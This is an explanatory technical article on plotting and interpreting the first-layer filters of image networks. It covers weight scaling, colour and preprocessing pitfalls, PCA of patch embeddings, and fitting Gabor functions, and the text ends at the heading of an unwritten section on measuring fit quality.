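# Visualising first-layer filters in neural networks: plots, Gabor fits and what they reveal

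## What a first-layer filter is and why its weights can be drawn

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The first layer receives raw data, such as the brightness of pixels, successive samples of a sound recording, or the cells of a spectrogram (a chart of how a sound's energy spreads over frequency and time). Each unit in that layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training and adds up the products. A *filter*, also called a kernel, is the set of one unit's weights, arranged in the shape of the patch of input they multiply.

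A first-layer filter has the same shape as a piece of the input, so researchers can draw it as a small image, a short waveform or a patch of spectrogram. In networks trained on photographs, many filters look like patches of stripes that fade towards the edges, a regular pattern close to a Gabor function. These pictures take very little computation to make, and papers on vision networks often print them. Judging how much they reveal about a network is harder, and requires first understanding the arithmetic that the weights perform.

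### A weighted sum, repeated across the input

Engineers designed filters by hand long before networks learned them. Gavves, in *Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives the Sobel filter as an example, a 3×3 grid that picks out vertical edges. Here it is beside two patches of an image, one uniformly grey and one with a dark left side and a bright right column:

```
filter          flat patch      vertical edge
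-1   0   1      5   5   5       0   0   1
-2   0   2      5   5   5       0   0   1
-1   0   1      5   5   5       0   0   1
```

The unit multiplies each pixel by the weight in the same place and adds the nine products. On the flat patch, the left column contributes −20 and the right column +20, so the output is 0. Any other uniform brightness also gives 0 because the weights sum to zero. On the edge, the output is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Moving the bright column to the left gives −4. If only the bottom row is bright, the output is −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. The output therefore measures contrast between left and right, its sign shows which side is brighter, and it is unaffected by contrast between top and bottom.

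A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position in the image and collects the outputs in a grid called the feature map. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the two-weight filter (1, −1), which subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. The test image is white with a black band four columns wide. Every row of the feature map is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, with the 1 where white turns to black and the −1 where black turns back to white. When the band runs horizontally instead, the whole map is zero. The chapter then starts from random weights and adjusts them using only the image and the desired feature map. It uses gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes weights in small steps that reduce the error. After ten steps, the weights are about 1.04 and −0.93.

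Most convolutional networks compute cross-correlation rather than true convolution, which mirrors the filter before applying it. MIT's *Linear Image Filtering* illustrates the difference with a filter shaped like a triangle pointing up. Cross-correlation gives its largest output on triangles that point up, and convolution on triangles that point down. Training reaches equivalent filters under either convention, but with cross-correlation the plotted weights appear the same way up as the pattern that excites the filter.

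Networks differ in their *stride*, the number of pixels the filter moves between one output and the next. Adam Mickiewicz University's *The Convolution Operation* gives the example of ResNet, a widely used image network. Its first-layer filters are 7 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, so an image 224 pixels wide (with a border of 3 extra pixels on each side) yields a feature map 112 pixels wide. A colour image has three *input channels*, a red, a green and a blue grid, and a filter needs weights for each, so an 11×11 colour filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. The unit sums its products over all three channels and usually adds a constant, the bias.

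The sum then passes through a fixed nonlinear function, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With the ReLU, a Sobel unit would still output 4 for an edge that is bright on the right, but 0 for the reversed edge. To detect both edges, a network would have to learn a second filter with the signs of its weights reversed.

### Why later layers have no such picture

Each weight in a first-layer filter multiplies the input value at a particular place in the data. In an image filter, a weight might multiply the red value of the pixel two rows up and one column left. In a sound filter, it multiplies the sample a certain number of steps earlier, and in a spectrogram filter, the energy at one frequency and one moment. The axes of a plot of the weights therefore have a meaning before training begins.

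That meaning comes from the data and the person plotting, and a network need not use it. Dive into Deep Learning's *LeNet* chapter considers the effect of scrambling the pixels of every image in the same random order. A fully connected network, in which each first-layer unit has a weight for every pixel, classifies small pictures of clothing with about 87% accuracy with or without the scrambling, which only reorders its weights. After training on scrambled images, its filters would look like static until someone put the weights back in the original order. A convolutional network does depend on which pixels are next to each other. In the same chapter, the accuracy of LeNet, a small convolutional network, fell from 89–90% to 85–86% when it was trained on the scrambled images.

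With the pixels in place, LeNet's first layer has six filters of 5×5 weights. Some have bright columns beside dark ones, like thicker versions of the pair (1, −1), and their feature maps are bright along the left or right edge of a garment. The feature maps of other filters show the garment's filled silhouette. Even so, Dive into Deep Learning calls a single 5×5 patch of weights hard to interpret, and prints each filter above the feature maps it produces.

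A second-layer filter can't be drawn as a single colour picture, because its inputs are the many feature maps produced by the first layer. In *Looking at parameters*, Fleuret plots both layers of AlexNet, the image classifier that made convolutional networks dominant in 2012. His copy has 64 first-layer filters of 3×11×11 weights, each of which makes one small colour picture. The second layer has 192 filters of 64×5×5 weights. Each needs 64 separate grey pictures, so the whole layer needs more than 12,000.

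Second-layer filters are harder to draw, and not only because they have many channels. Each weight multiplies the output of a first-layer unit after the nonlinearity, and that output doesn't correspond to a colour or brightness. The channels also have no natural order, since shuffling them and rearranging the next layer's weights to match leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Only the two spatial axes still correspond to positions in the image. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) keeps these axes and compresses the many channels of a later filter into three, shown as red, green and blue. The result shows where the weights are large, but the colours stand for mixtures of learned features, which someone must first identify by other means.

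Without a nonlinearity between them, two layers would collapse into one filter over the pixels, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Voss and colleagues multiply the weights of successive layers together to trace later weights back to the pixels despite the nonlinearities. They often find this useful, but they also found a case in which it is misleading. Some units in InceptionV1, another image classifier, respond to boundaries between coarse and fine texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture excites such a unit through one route and inhibits it through another, depending on the context. The two effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so the unit appears not to depend on fine texture.

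### The input that excites a linear unit most

The first-layer plot has a second attraction: the picture of the weights is also, in a precise sense, a picture of the unit's favourite input. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto put it briefly: a first-layer neuron is most active when the input looks like its weights. The proof takes a few lines. Write the weights as a list **w** and the patch as a list **x**. Their weighted sum is

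**w** · **x** = |**w**| |**x**| cos θ,

where the bars denote length (the square root of the sum of squares) and θ is the angle between the two lists, viewed as directions in space. After training, |**w**| is fixed. If |**x**| is free to grow there is no best input, because doubling the contrast of a patch doubles the response. MIT describes the practical effect when a programmer slides a template of the letter "a" over a page of text: the brightest regions give the highest scores, whatever they contain. So one must hold the length of the *input* constant. The response is then largest when cos θ = 1, which happens exactly when **x** is a positive multiple of **w**.

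The Sobel filter responds more strongly to a half-strength copy of itself than to the clean edge above, although both patches have length √3. The filter's length is √12, so the largest response that any patch of length √3 can produce is √36 = 6. The copy, with values from −1 to 1, reaches 6, while the edge yields only 4. Negative brightness makes sense if pixel values are measured from their average, as they usually are in practice. If instead each pixel may take any value from 0 to 1, the best patch has 1 wherever the weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. This is a hard edge, and its response of 4 is the maximum. The preferred input therefore depends on which inputs are allowed. The bias and a rising nonlinearity such as the ReLU do not change which patch is preferred, as long as that patch's total, including the bias, is above zero.

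The plot shows "what the unit looks for" only in the sense that it shows which patch of a given vector length produces the largest output. The unit reduces nine pixels to one number, so many different patches produce the same output. A lone pixel of brightness 2 at the middle of the right-hand column gives the Sobel unit an output of 4, the same as the edge, and adding uniform brightness to either patch does not change the output.

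### Frequency response, principal components and whitening

Plotting a filter's weights is one way to describe it, and measuring its response to pure waves is another. A striped image whose brightness varies as a sine wave has a *spatial frequency*, the number of light-dark cycles per pixel, and the Fourier transform rewrites any image as a sum of such waves. These waves are convenient because a filter that acts the same way at every position turns each one into a wave of the same frequency, changing only its size and phase (its shift along the axis), as Simoncelli derives in *Review of Linear Systems Theory*. The *frequency response* is the factor by which the size changes at each frequency.

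The response of the filter (1, −1) to different frequencies can be worked out by hand. A constant row of pixels, a wave of frequency zero, gives 0. The repeating row 1, 0, −1, 0, a wave with a quarter of a cycle per pixel, gives 1, 1, −1, −1, a wave √2 times as large. The fastest alternation, 1, −1, 1, −1, gives 2, −2, 2, −2, which is twice as large. The filter is high-pass because it suppresses slow changes and amplifies fast ones. A low-pass filter does the reverse, and a band-pass filter responds to a middle range of frequencies and suppresses both ends.

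The frequency response describes only the filter, so seeing how the filter suits the data also requires a description of the data. In photographs, nearby pixels resemble each other. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured a correlation above 0.5 between the colours of pixels ten positions apart. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds new axes along which such data are uncorrelated, ordered by how much the data vary along each. These axes are the eigenvectors of the matrix Σ**pp**ᵀ, summed over all patches **p**.

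Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The two principal components are their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The sum has variance 1.9 and the difference only 0.1, so nearly all the variation is in the brightness that the pixels share. *Whitening* divides each component by its standard deviation, 1.38 for the sum and 0.32 for the difference, so that both end up with variance 1. This multiplies the sum by 0.73 and the difference by 3.16.

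The sum of two neighbouring pixels changes slowly across an image and the difference changes fast, so whitening a photograph boosts its high frequencies. Components correspond to frequencies in larger patches too, so Chowers and Weiss use the principal components of image patches instead of pure waves to compare first layers whose filters are only 3×3 pixels. Whitening also amplifies noise, because it boosts the weakest components most, and in real images noise makes up the largest share of those. The theories of vision that first proposed whitening therefore limit it to components much stronger than the noise.

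### Gabor functions and the visual cortex

A Gabor function is a wave multiplied by a Gaussian, or bell curve, so that a few stripes stand out in the middle and fade to nothing around them. It is a compromise between a pure wave and a single pixel. A pure wave covers the whole image, so a strong response to it shows that stripes of that width are present but not where they are, while a single pixel gives a position but no stripe width. If a crest of the wave lies at the centre of the Gabor function, the pattern resembles a bar. If the wave crosses zero there, the pattern resembles an edge, of which the Sobel filter is a crude version. A Gabor filter is band-pass and selective for orientation. A wider bell curve includes more stripes, which narrows the range of frequencies the filter responds to but makes the position less precise. According to MIT's *Filter Banks*, no other function locates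 a pattern as well in position and frequency at once.

Dennis Gabor introduced these functions in 1946, for one-dimensional signals. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* traces convolutional networks back to experiments on cats and monkeys, from 1959 onwards, in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex that responded to bars and edges of a particular orientation in a small part of the visual field. They called one class of these neurons simple cells. The response of a simple cell is roughly a weighted sum over that region, and during the 1980s several researchers, including John Daugman, described the weights as Gabor functions. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained similar patterns from sparse coding, a method that rebuilds patches of photographs from as few elements as possible. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey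 Hinton trained AlexNet only to name the objects in photographs, but many of its first-layer filters are still striped patches of the same kind. The layer, which *GaborNet* (2019) reproduces, has 96 filters of 11×11×3 weights.

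## Turning the weights of an image network into pictures

About a dozen lines of code turn the 96 × 363 = 34,848 weights in AlexNet's first layer into a picture. Writing them involves choices about scale, colour and units, and a poor choice can make a useless filter look important or swap red for blue.

### From array to grid

Caffe, an early deep-learning library, includes a notebook that draws the filters of a close copy of AlexNet. The code extracts the weights as an array of shape (96, 3, 11, 11), for 96 filters, 3 colour channels, 11 rows and 11 columns. Plotting software expects the colour channels last, so the code reorders the axes to (96, 11, 11, 3). Other libraries store the axes differently. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) uses the Keras library to extract the first layer of VGG16, an image classifier with small filters, and gets an array of shape (3, 3, 3, 64), with the filters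 last. Three of those axes have the same length, so code that mixes up the colour channels and the pixel rows will run without an error but draw the filters incorrectly.

Next, the notebook subtracts the layer's smallest weight from every weight and divides by the largest result, so that all the values lie between 0 and 1. It adds a one-pixel border to each filter and arranges the filters in a ten-by-ten grid, with four cells empty. The picture is only 120 pixels wide, so the notebook finally enlarges it with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which turns each weight into a block of uniform colour. Smooth interpolation looks nicer, but it adds gradual shading that isn't in the weights, and on a 3×3 filter this shading would make up most of the visible pattern.

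A filter's position in the grid is arbitrary because the units of a layer have no natural order, but sorting them can make a plot easier to read. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin et al., 2021) sorts a plot of hidden units roughly from low to high frequency and places each unit beside the one closest to its inverse.

The plotting function in the Caffe notebook can overwrite the network's own weights, because it rescales the array in place and reordering axes in NumPy does not copy the data. The filter plot also shows red and blue swapped. The network takes its colour channels in the order blue, green, red, and the notebook corrects for this when it draws photographs but not when it draws filters.

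Some tools don't use colour. *In situ TensorView* (2018) presents a tool that monitors networks as they train and draws each channel of a filter as a separate tile. VGG16's 64 first-layer filters therefore fill 192 tiles, and a reader has to compare three tiles to see that a filter contrasts red with green.

### Scaling weights to the display range

Weights can be positive or negative and have no fixed limit, while a screen shows each colour at a level from 0 to 255. *Neural Networks for Chess* prints the nine weights that one VGG16 filter applies to the first colour channel. In hundredths, so that 42 stands for 0.42, they are:

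```
 42   37   -6
 27    3  -36
 -5  -26  -35
```

This filter is a diagonal edge, positive at the upper left and negative at the lower right, and its weights add up to almost zero. Suppose the layer also had a nearly dead copy of it, with every weight a hundred times smaller. The table gives the display levels for each filter's largest weight, a weight of zero, and its most negative weight.

| Scaling | Strong filter (0.42, 0, −0.36) | Nearly dead filter (0.0042, 0, −0.0036) |
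|---|---|---|
| Each filter's own minimum and maximum | 255, 118, 0 | 255, 118, 0 |
| Symmetrical about zero, each filter separately | 255, 128, 18 | 255, 128, 18 |
| Symmetrical about zero, one scale for both | 255, 128, 18 | 129, 128, 126 |

Scaling a filter by its own minimum and maximum means computing 255 × (w − min) / (max − min) for each weight w. Making all the weights a hundred times smaller shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the new filter looks identical to the original. The formula also cancels any constant added to all the weights. Adding 0.5 to all nine would leave the picture unchanged, but the filter would then respond strongly to uniform brightness, which the original almost ignores.

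Symmetrical scaling maps each weight w to the pixel value 127.5 × (1 + w/m), where m is the largest absolute weight. Zero is always mid-grey, so lighter pixels are positive weights and darker pixels are negative ones. If m is computed separately for each filter, a nearly dead filter looks as vivid as a strong one. It appears as an even grey only when the whole layer shares one value of m.

Caffe's notebook applies one scale to all the filters, from the layer's minimum to its maximum, so zero has the same shade in every filter, though that shade isn't exactly mid-grey. PyTorch's *torchvision.utils.make_grid* does no scaling by default. Its `normalize` option applies one scale to the whole set, and adding `scale_each` scales each filter separately. The user can also set the limits, for instance to −m and m.

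sklearn-theano's *Visualization of first layer filters*, which draws the filters of an image network called OverFeat, goes furthest in the other direction. Its code finds a separate minimum and maximum for every colour channel of every filter. This discards the relative strength of the colours as well as that of the filters. If a filter has strong red weights and only faint noise in green and blue, the plot will show three equally strong channels, and the noise will look like bright speckle.

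With a shared scale, though, one extreme weight can wash out the whole plot. If another filter in the layer had a weight of 4.2, the strong filter above would span only levels 117 to 140. One remedy is to clip the few largest weights. Another is to draw each filter on its own symmetrical scale and print the length of its weight vector beside it, which restores the information lost in scaling.

The best scale depends on the purpose of the plot. According to *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Krizhevsky and colleagues drew AlexNet's filters to judge whether the trained weights differed from random ones. Scaling each filter separately suits that purpose because it makes faint stripes visible, and even a faint stripe is evidence of learning. But separate scales are a poor guide to which filters matter, and they can hide dead filters, which may be a sign of training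 problems.

### Reading the colours

A colour plot treats the three weights at each position as amounts of red, green and blue. With symmetrical scaling, three zero weights become the levels 128, 128, 128, which is mid-grey. The grey around a striped patch therefore marks the part of the input that has no effect on the unit. Black stands for strongly negative weights in all three channels, not for zero weights. Equal weights give a shade between black and white, so a filter without colour adds up the three channels, and hue does not affect its output.

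Negative weights in a single channel are less intuitive. In *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, Krizhevsky (2009) trained restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that learn the statistics of their inputs without labels, on small colour photographs, and explained how to read such weights in the filters. Purple is "negative green", because lowering the green level leaves red and blue higher than it. Likewise, yellow is negative blue, and turquoise is negative red. Yellow can also come from positive weights on red and green, but the two yellows differ in brightness. On a symmetrical scale, positive red and green give a pale yellow, and negative blue gives a dark olive.

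Splitting the weights into brightness and colour makes such plots easier to read. For example, the red, green and blue weights (0.3, 0.1, −0.1) at one position average 0.1, so they are the sum of a brightness part (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and a colour part (0.2, 0, −0.2). The brightness part contributes 0.1 times the sum of the three pixel values to the unit's response. The colour part responds to the difference between red and blue, and contributes nothing on a grey pixel because its weights sum to zero. The squared lengths of the two parts, 0.03 for brightness and 0.08 for colour, add up to the squared length of the original weights, so about 73% of the squared weight at this position is in colour. Adding up the squared lengths over all positions measures how colourful the whole filter is.

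In Krizhevsky's plots, the colour filters had low spatial frequencies and the black-and-white filters had high ones. He speculated that a good model of photographs needs the exact positions of edges but only rough information about colour.

Some networks receive images with brightness and colour already separated. Li, Fan and Wang, in *Unsupervised feature learning with sparse autoencoders in YUV space*, trained on images in the YUV format common in video compression, which has one channel for brightness and two for colour differences. Drawing a filter's Y, U and V weights directly as red, green and blue would give meaningless colours, because the weights multiply YUV values rather than RGB ones. The same problem arises whenever the pixels are transformed before they reach the first layer.

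### Undoing the preprocessing

Many kinds of preprocessing subtract an average image **μ** from the pixels **x** and multiply the result by a matrix **M**. A filter with weights **v** then computes

**v** · **M**(**x** − **μ**) = (**M**ᵀ**v**) · **x** − **v** · **Mμ**.

The last term is the same for every image and acts as part of the bias. The unit therefore in effect applies the weights **M**ᵀ**v** to the pixels, which are the learned weights multiplied by the transpose of the preprocessing matrix. **M** is the matrix that converts red, green and blue to YUV for YUV inputs, and the whitening matrix for whitened inputs. ZCA whitening, a common form for images whose output still looks like a picture, uses a symmetric matrix, which equals its own transpose. *Deep Learning 9_深度学习UFLDL教程*, a worked solution to a Stanford tutorial exercise, therefore multiplies its learned weights by the ZCA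 matrix before displaying them.

The multiplication can change the apparent type of a filter. Take again the two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.9, where whitening multiplies the sum by 0.73 and the difference by 3.16. Turned back into pixels, this gives the ZCA matrix

```
 1.94  -1.22
-1.22   1.94
```

A filter (1, 0) on the whitened data looks like a single bright point. Converted to pixels, it becomes (1.94, −1.22), which contrasts neighbouring pixels much as the (1, −1) filter does. Someone who plotted the learned weights without converting them would report that the unit copies one pixel, when it detects an edge.

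Multiplying the same filter by the inverse of the whitening matrix instead gives (0.85, 0.53), the pair of pixel values that whitening turns into (1, 0). This pair is an input, and drawing it as if it were the weights would make the filter look like a smooth patch of brightness.

Krizhevsky plotted the filters learned from whitened images without converting them, and labelled them as being in the "whitened domain". He also trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on unwhitened images, and its filters were generally larger. His explanation was that one green pixel in a whitened image can stand for a whole green region in the original, just as the point (1, 0) stands for brightness in both pixels. The two networks' filters are in different units, so readers cannot directly compare their sizes on the page.

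In a simpler case, preprocessing divides each colour channel by its standard deviation σ, so a learned weight v becomes v/σ in pixel units. If blue varies half as much as red, a unit with equal learned weights for the two channels is twice as sensitive to blue in pixel units. The size of the weights also depends on the overall range of the inputs. Caffe's copy of AlexNet takes pixel values from 0 to 255, and the same filter would need weights 255 times larger to give the same output on pixels from 0 to 1. Weights from two networks are comparable in size only after conversion to the same units.

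Batch normalisation rescales a filter's output. In training, it subtracts the output's mean over a batch of images, divides by its standard deviation *s*, and multiplies by a learned factor γ. Trained networks use stored averages for the mean and *s*. If this happens before the nonlinearity, the effective filter is γ/*s* times the plotted one. Suppose a strong filter's output has a standard deviation of 2, and the output of a weak copy has a standard deviation of 0.02. If γ = 1 for both, the two filters become identical after batch normalisation. Plotting them on a shared display scale would then be misleading unless each filter were first multiplied by its γ/*s*. A filter can also look strong in a plot but contribute almost nothing because its γ is close to zero.

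### Fourier magnitudes and the trouble with 3×3 filters

Plotting the magnitude of each filter's two-dimensional Fourier transform, which is its frequency response, makes it easier to compare the width and direction of stripes across many filters. With frequency zero in the middle, a Gabor-like filter produces two blobs on opposite sides of the centre. Their distance from the centre is the spatial frequency, their size shows the bandwidth, and the line through them runs at right angles to the stripes. The blobs come in pairs because real-valued weights give the same magnitude at opposite frequencies. The plot omits phase and position, so reversing the signs of a filter or moving its pattern within the patch leaves the magnitudes unchanged. Sound filters have only one axis, so a single sorted chart can show the responses of a whole layer.

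The transform has only as many frequencies as the filter has pixels. Along each axis, an 11×11 filter can distinguish waves of 0, 1/11, 2/11 and so on up to 5/11 of a cycle per pixel, while a 3×3 filter can distinguish only 0 and 1/3. For the VGG16 filter above, the magnitude is 1.24 for the wave that varies from left to right, 1.21 for the one that varies from top to bottom, 0.44 and 0.15 for the two diagonal waves, and 0.01 for uniform brightness. The filter is an obvious diagonal edge, but the transform represents it mainly as almost equal amounts of horizontal and vertical variation. Surrounding the filter with zeros before the transform gives a smoother plot, but the plot is still interpolated from nine numbers.

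Plotting the weights of a 3×3 filter does not work much better. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) attributes the readability of AlexNet's filters partly to their width of 11 pixels, which is enough to make patterns visible. A filter three pixels wide can hold at most one cycle of a wave, with no room for stripes to fade out. Its plot can show a rough edge, a spot or a colour preference, but can hardly show whether the filter is a Gabor function.

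### Patch embeddings and their principal components

Vision transformers have the opposite problem, because their filters are large and numerous. These networks cut an image into square patches, and their first layer, the patch embedding, turns each patch into a vector. This layer is a convolution whose stride equals the width of its filters, so the patches don't overlap. In ViT-L/32, one of the original vision transformers, the layer has 1,024 filters, each with 3,072 weights (32 × 32 pixels in three colours).

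*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) plots the leading principal components of the first-layer filters instead of printing every filter. Each filter is a list of 3,072 numbers, and the principal components are the directions along which the filters vary most. Each component is also a list of 3,072 numbers, so it can be drawn as a 32×32 colour picture. The components show smooth patterns of stripes and colour, and the paper describes them as "plausible basis functions" for the fine structure within a patch.

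A principal component describes the layer as a whole and need not resemble any unit's filter. Suppose the filters cover just two pixels. Half of them are (1, 0.2) and half are (0.2, 1), with positive and negative versions equally common. Every unit then depends mainly on one pixel, but the leading component, with 69% of the variation, is the sum of the two pixels, and the other is their difference. A plot of these components would show uniform brightness and an edge, neither of which any unit computes. In a full-sized layer, many small Gabor filters at different positions can produce components that are waves across the whole patch, so smooth waves in a PCA plot are not evidence that the individual filters are wide.

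PCA can also hide noise. Suppose a layer's filters have 768 weights each, with 10% of their squared length split evenly among ten shared patterns and 90% in random noise. The noise spreads over all 768 directions, about 0.12% in each, while each shared pattern has 1%. The ten leading components would look fairly clean, although an individual filter would look like static.

MLP-Mixer also begins with a patch embedding, but it combines the patches with fully connected layers. Tolstikhin and colleagues plotted its individual embedding units after training on JFT-300M, a very large image dataset. The units were Gabor-like and had low frequencies when the patches were 32×32 pixels, but most had high frequencies and no clear structure when the patches were 16×16. A plot of only the leading components could have hidden that difference.

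The effect of patch size does not appear in every architecture. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) introduces ConvMixer, which follows its patch embedding with convolutions, and shows all the embedding filters for patches of 14 and 7 pixels. Both sets contain Gabor-like filters, blobs of colour and rough edge detectors, and the smaller filters look like shrunken versions of the larger ones. Some filters look like noise, which may indicate too little regularisation, training or data. The paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from these observations.

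There is more reason to plot individual units in ConvMixer than in a vision transformer, where PCA is easier to justify. *Visualizing Weights* points out that the components of a set of weights no longer line up with the activation functions, which makes them harder to analyse. This matters in ConvMixer because it applies a nonlinear function to each embedding unit separately. A vision transformer applies no such function directly to its embedding. Its next layers can read any mixture of units about as easily as a single unit, so there is less reason to treat an individual filter as the thing the network uses.

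PCA plots can still reveal differences between training methods. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) built vision transformers whose layers respond predictably when the image is mirrored or rotated by a quarter turn. They trained the models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with either DeiT III, which uses the labels, or DINOv2, which does not. The embedding has six types of filter, which behave differently under rotation and mirroring. The paper shows the top 16 principal components of each type.

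DINOv2 seems to produce more high-frequency patterns and DeiT III clearer ones. Nordström and colleagues note a similar contrast between ordinary vision transformers trained by the two methods, so the special architecture alone is unlikely to cause the difference. DeiT III also appears to give round patterns for the filters that must stay the same under every quarter turn and mirroring. The architecture guarantees part of that symmetry, but it would also allow a cross or a checkerboard, so the roundness comes from training. These are all judgements by eye. Measuring how much of each layer's weight lies at high frequencies would show whether the contrast holds for the filters as a whole or only for their leading components.

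## Fitting a Gabor function to a filter

Fitting a Gabor function to a filter describes it with eight numbers that anyone can sort, average and compare. Comparing filters by eye works for a few, but not for a layer of 96, and two people may disagree about the same plot. The method comes from neuroscience, where Jones and Palmer applied it to simple cells in cats in 1987, as Movellan notes in *Tutorial on Gabor Filters*. Deciding which fits to trust is much of the work, because a fitting program returns eight numbers for any filter, even one made of noise.

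### The formula and its eight parameters

Xiong, Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues (2015), in *Diversity priors for learning early visual features*, write the function as follows:

```
G(x, y) = A · cos(2πf·x′ + φ) · exp(−x′²/(2σx²) − y′²/(2σy²))

x′ =  (x − x0)·cos θ + (y − y0)·sin θ
y′ = −(x − x0)·sin θ + (y − y0)·cos θ
```

The last two lines move the origin to the filter's centre, (x0, y0), and turn the axes so that x′ runs across the stripes and y′ runs along them. The angle θ is the direction in which the wave varies, so the stripes run at θ + 90°. The cosine is the wave, and f is its frequency in cycles per pixel. The exponential is the Gaussian envelope, with width σx across the stripes and σy along them. The envelope falls to 61% of its peak one width from the centre and to 14% two widths away. The amplitude A sets the overall strength. The phase φ sets the wave's position under the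 envelope. A phase of 0° puts a light bar at the centre, 180° a dark bar, and 90° or −90° an edge.

Take an 11×11 filter centred on its middle pixel, with θ = 0°, A = 1, a frequency of 0.2 cycles per pixel (one cycle every 5 pixels) and a width σx of 2.5 pixels. Its middle row is

```
φ = 0°     0.14  0.09 −0.39 −0.59  0.29  1.00  0.29 −0.59 −0.39  0.09  0.14
φ = −90°   0.00  0.26  0.29 −0.43 −0.88  0.00  0.88  0.43 −0.29 −0.26  0.00
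```

The other rows repeat these values, scaled down more the farther the row is from the middle. The first version is even (mirroring leaves it unchanged) and the second is odd (mirroring reverses its signs).

Papers write the formula differently, and their parameters don't always mean the same thing. Movellan's version has nine parameters because it lets the envelope tilt relative to the stripes. In the cat neurons that Jones and Palmer measured, the median tilt was only about 10°, so the eight-parameter version is a reasonable simplification. Movellan also describes the envelope by a number *a* that gets smaller as the envelope gets wider. The equivalent σ is 0.4/*a*, so an *a* of 1/50 means a σ of 20 pixels, not 50. *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference* (Livezey, Bujan and Sommer, 2016) uses a sine instead of a cosine and measures the wave from the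 origin of the pixel grid instead of the centre of the envelope, so a phase of zero in its formula doesn't mean that the filter is even.

Even within one version of the formula, different parameters can describe the same filter. Adding 180° to θ reverses the signs of x′ and y′. The envelope depends only on their squares, so it stays the same, while the wave becomes cos(−2πf·x′ + φ), which equals cos(2πf·x′ − φ). So θ = 30° with φ = 90° gives the same filter as θ = 210° with φ = −90°. Reversing the sign of A is also equivalent to adding 180° to φ. A fitting program may return any of these, depending on where its search began, so a chart of the raw phases would be meaningless.

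One way to remove the ambiguity is to make A and f positive, keep θ between 0° and 180°, and let φ run from −180° to 180°. In *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) fitted 64 filters of 7×7 pixels from a network trained on small photographs. They call a filter odd if the size of its phase is between 45° and 135°, and even otherwise. In the preprint, they let the angle of odd filters run through the full 360°, so swapping the light and dark sides of an edge turns its angle by 180°. Even filters need only 180°, because a bar looks the same after half a turn. Either convention works, but angles must be converted from one to the other before they can be compared.

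### Reducing colour to one channel

The Gabor formula gives one value at each position, while a colour filter has three weights at each position. The simplest solution is to average the red, green and blue weights and fit the result. This keeps the brightness part of the filter and discards the colour part. For example, if the green weights are the red weights with their signs reversed, and the blue weights are zero, the average is zero everywhere.

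Singular value decomposition handles such filters better. It treats an 11×11 colour filter as a table of 121 positions by 3 channels and rewrites it as a sum of at most three terms, ordered by size. Each term is one spatial pattern multiplied by one fixed mixture of colours. The red-green filter needs only one term, which is the pattern of the red weights multiplied by the colour mixture "red minus green". The Gabor function is then fitted to that pattern.

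A filter that combines a black-and-white edge with a blue-yellow blob needs two terms, and keeping only the larger one loses one of the two patterns. A study that reduces its filters this way should report how much of the squared weight the leading term contains. Bertoni and colleagues avoided the problem by converting their photographs to grey before training.

### Searching for the best parameters

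Fitting usually means minimising the sum of squared differences between the filter's weights and the Gabor function. No formula gives the answer directly, so a program starts from a guess and improves it in small steps. The program can easily get stuck. For example, if the filter has a frequency of 0.2 and the guess is 0.4, their stripes line up in some places and clash in others, and a small change in frequency may not improve the fit.

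The highest peak of the Fourier transform gives a good first guess for the frequency and direction of the wave. For the example filter, the nearest frequency available from an 11-pixel row is 0.182, and padding the row with zeros to 64 pixels improves the guess to 0.203. The average pixel position, weighted by the square of each filter weight, gives a first guess for the centre, and the spread around it gives one for the widths.

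*How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow?* (2020) uses a similar two-step method on units deep inside a network that estimates motion. A grid search finds the moving wave that excites each unit most, and a bounded search then refines the parameters. The study fits the units' responses rather than their weights, but the procedure can also be applied to first-layer weights.

Amplitude and phase don't need a guess. Because

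A cos(2πf·x′ + φ) = (A cos φ) cos(2πf·x′) − (A sin φ) sin(2πf·x′),

the function is a weighted sum of an even and an odd Gabor function. Once the other six parameters are fixed, ordinary linear regression finds the best two weights, and A and φ follow from them. The difficult search then has six dimensions instead of eight.

Bounds keep the search away from impossible answers. At whole pixels, a wave of 0.8 cycles per pixel has the same values as one of 0.2, so for vertical or horizontal stripes, frequencies above 0.5 only duplicate lower ones. Livezey and colleagues keep the wavelength above 2√2 (about 2.8) pixels, and search over the logarithms of the squared envelope widths, which guarantees positive widths. Their cautious wavelength bound also excludes the alternation 1, −1, 1, −1, which has a wavelength of 2 pixels and can occur in a real filter.

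Even a good starting guess can lead to a poor fit, so most careful procedures try several. Lörincz, Palotai and Szirtes (2012), in *Efficient Sparse Coding in Early Sensory Processing*, run each fit from 20 random starting points and keep the best. Livezey and colleagues first find the centre by fitting an envelope to a blurred version of the filter's absolute values, starting from several widths. They then try a range of directions and frequencies, readjust the centre, widths and phase, and finally fit all the parameters together. Xiong and colleagues use the Nelder–Mead simplex method, a general-purpose search that doesn't need gradients, and describe their fits as "not very reliable".

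### Measuring the fit

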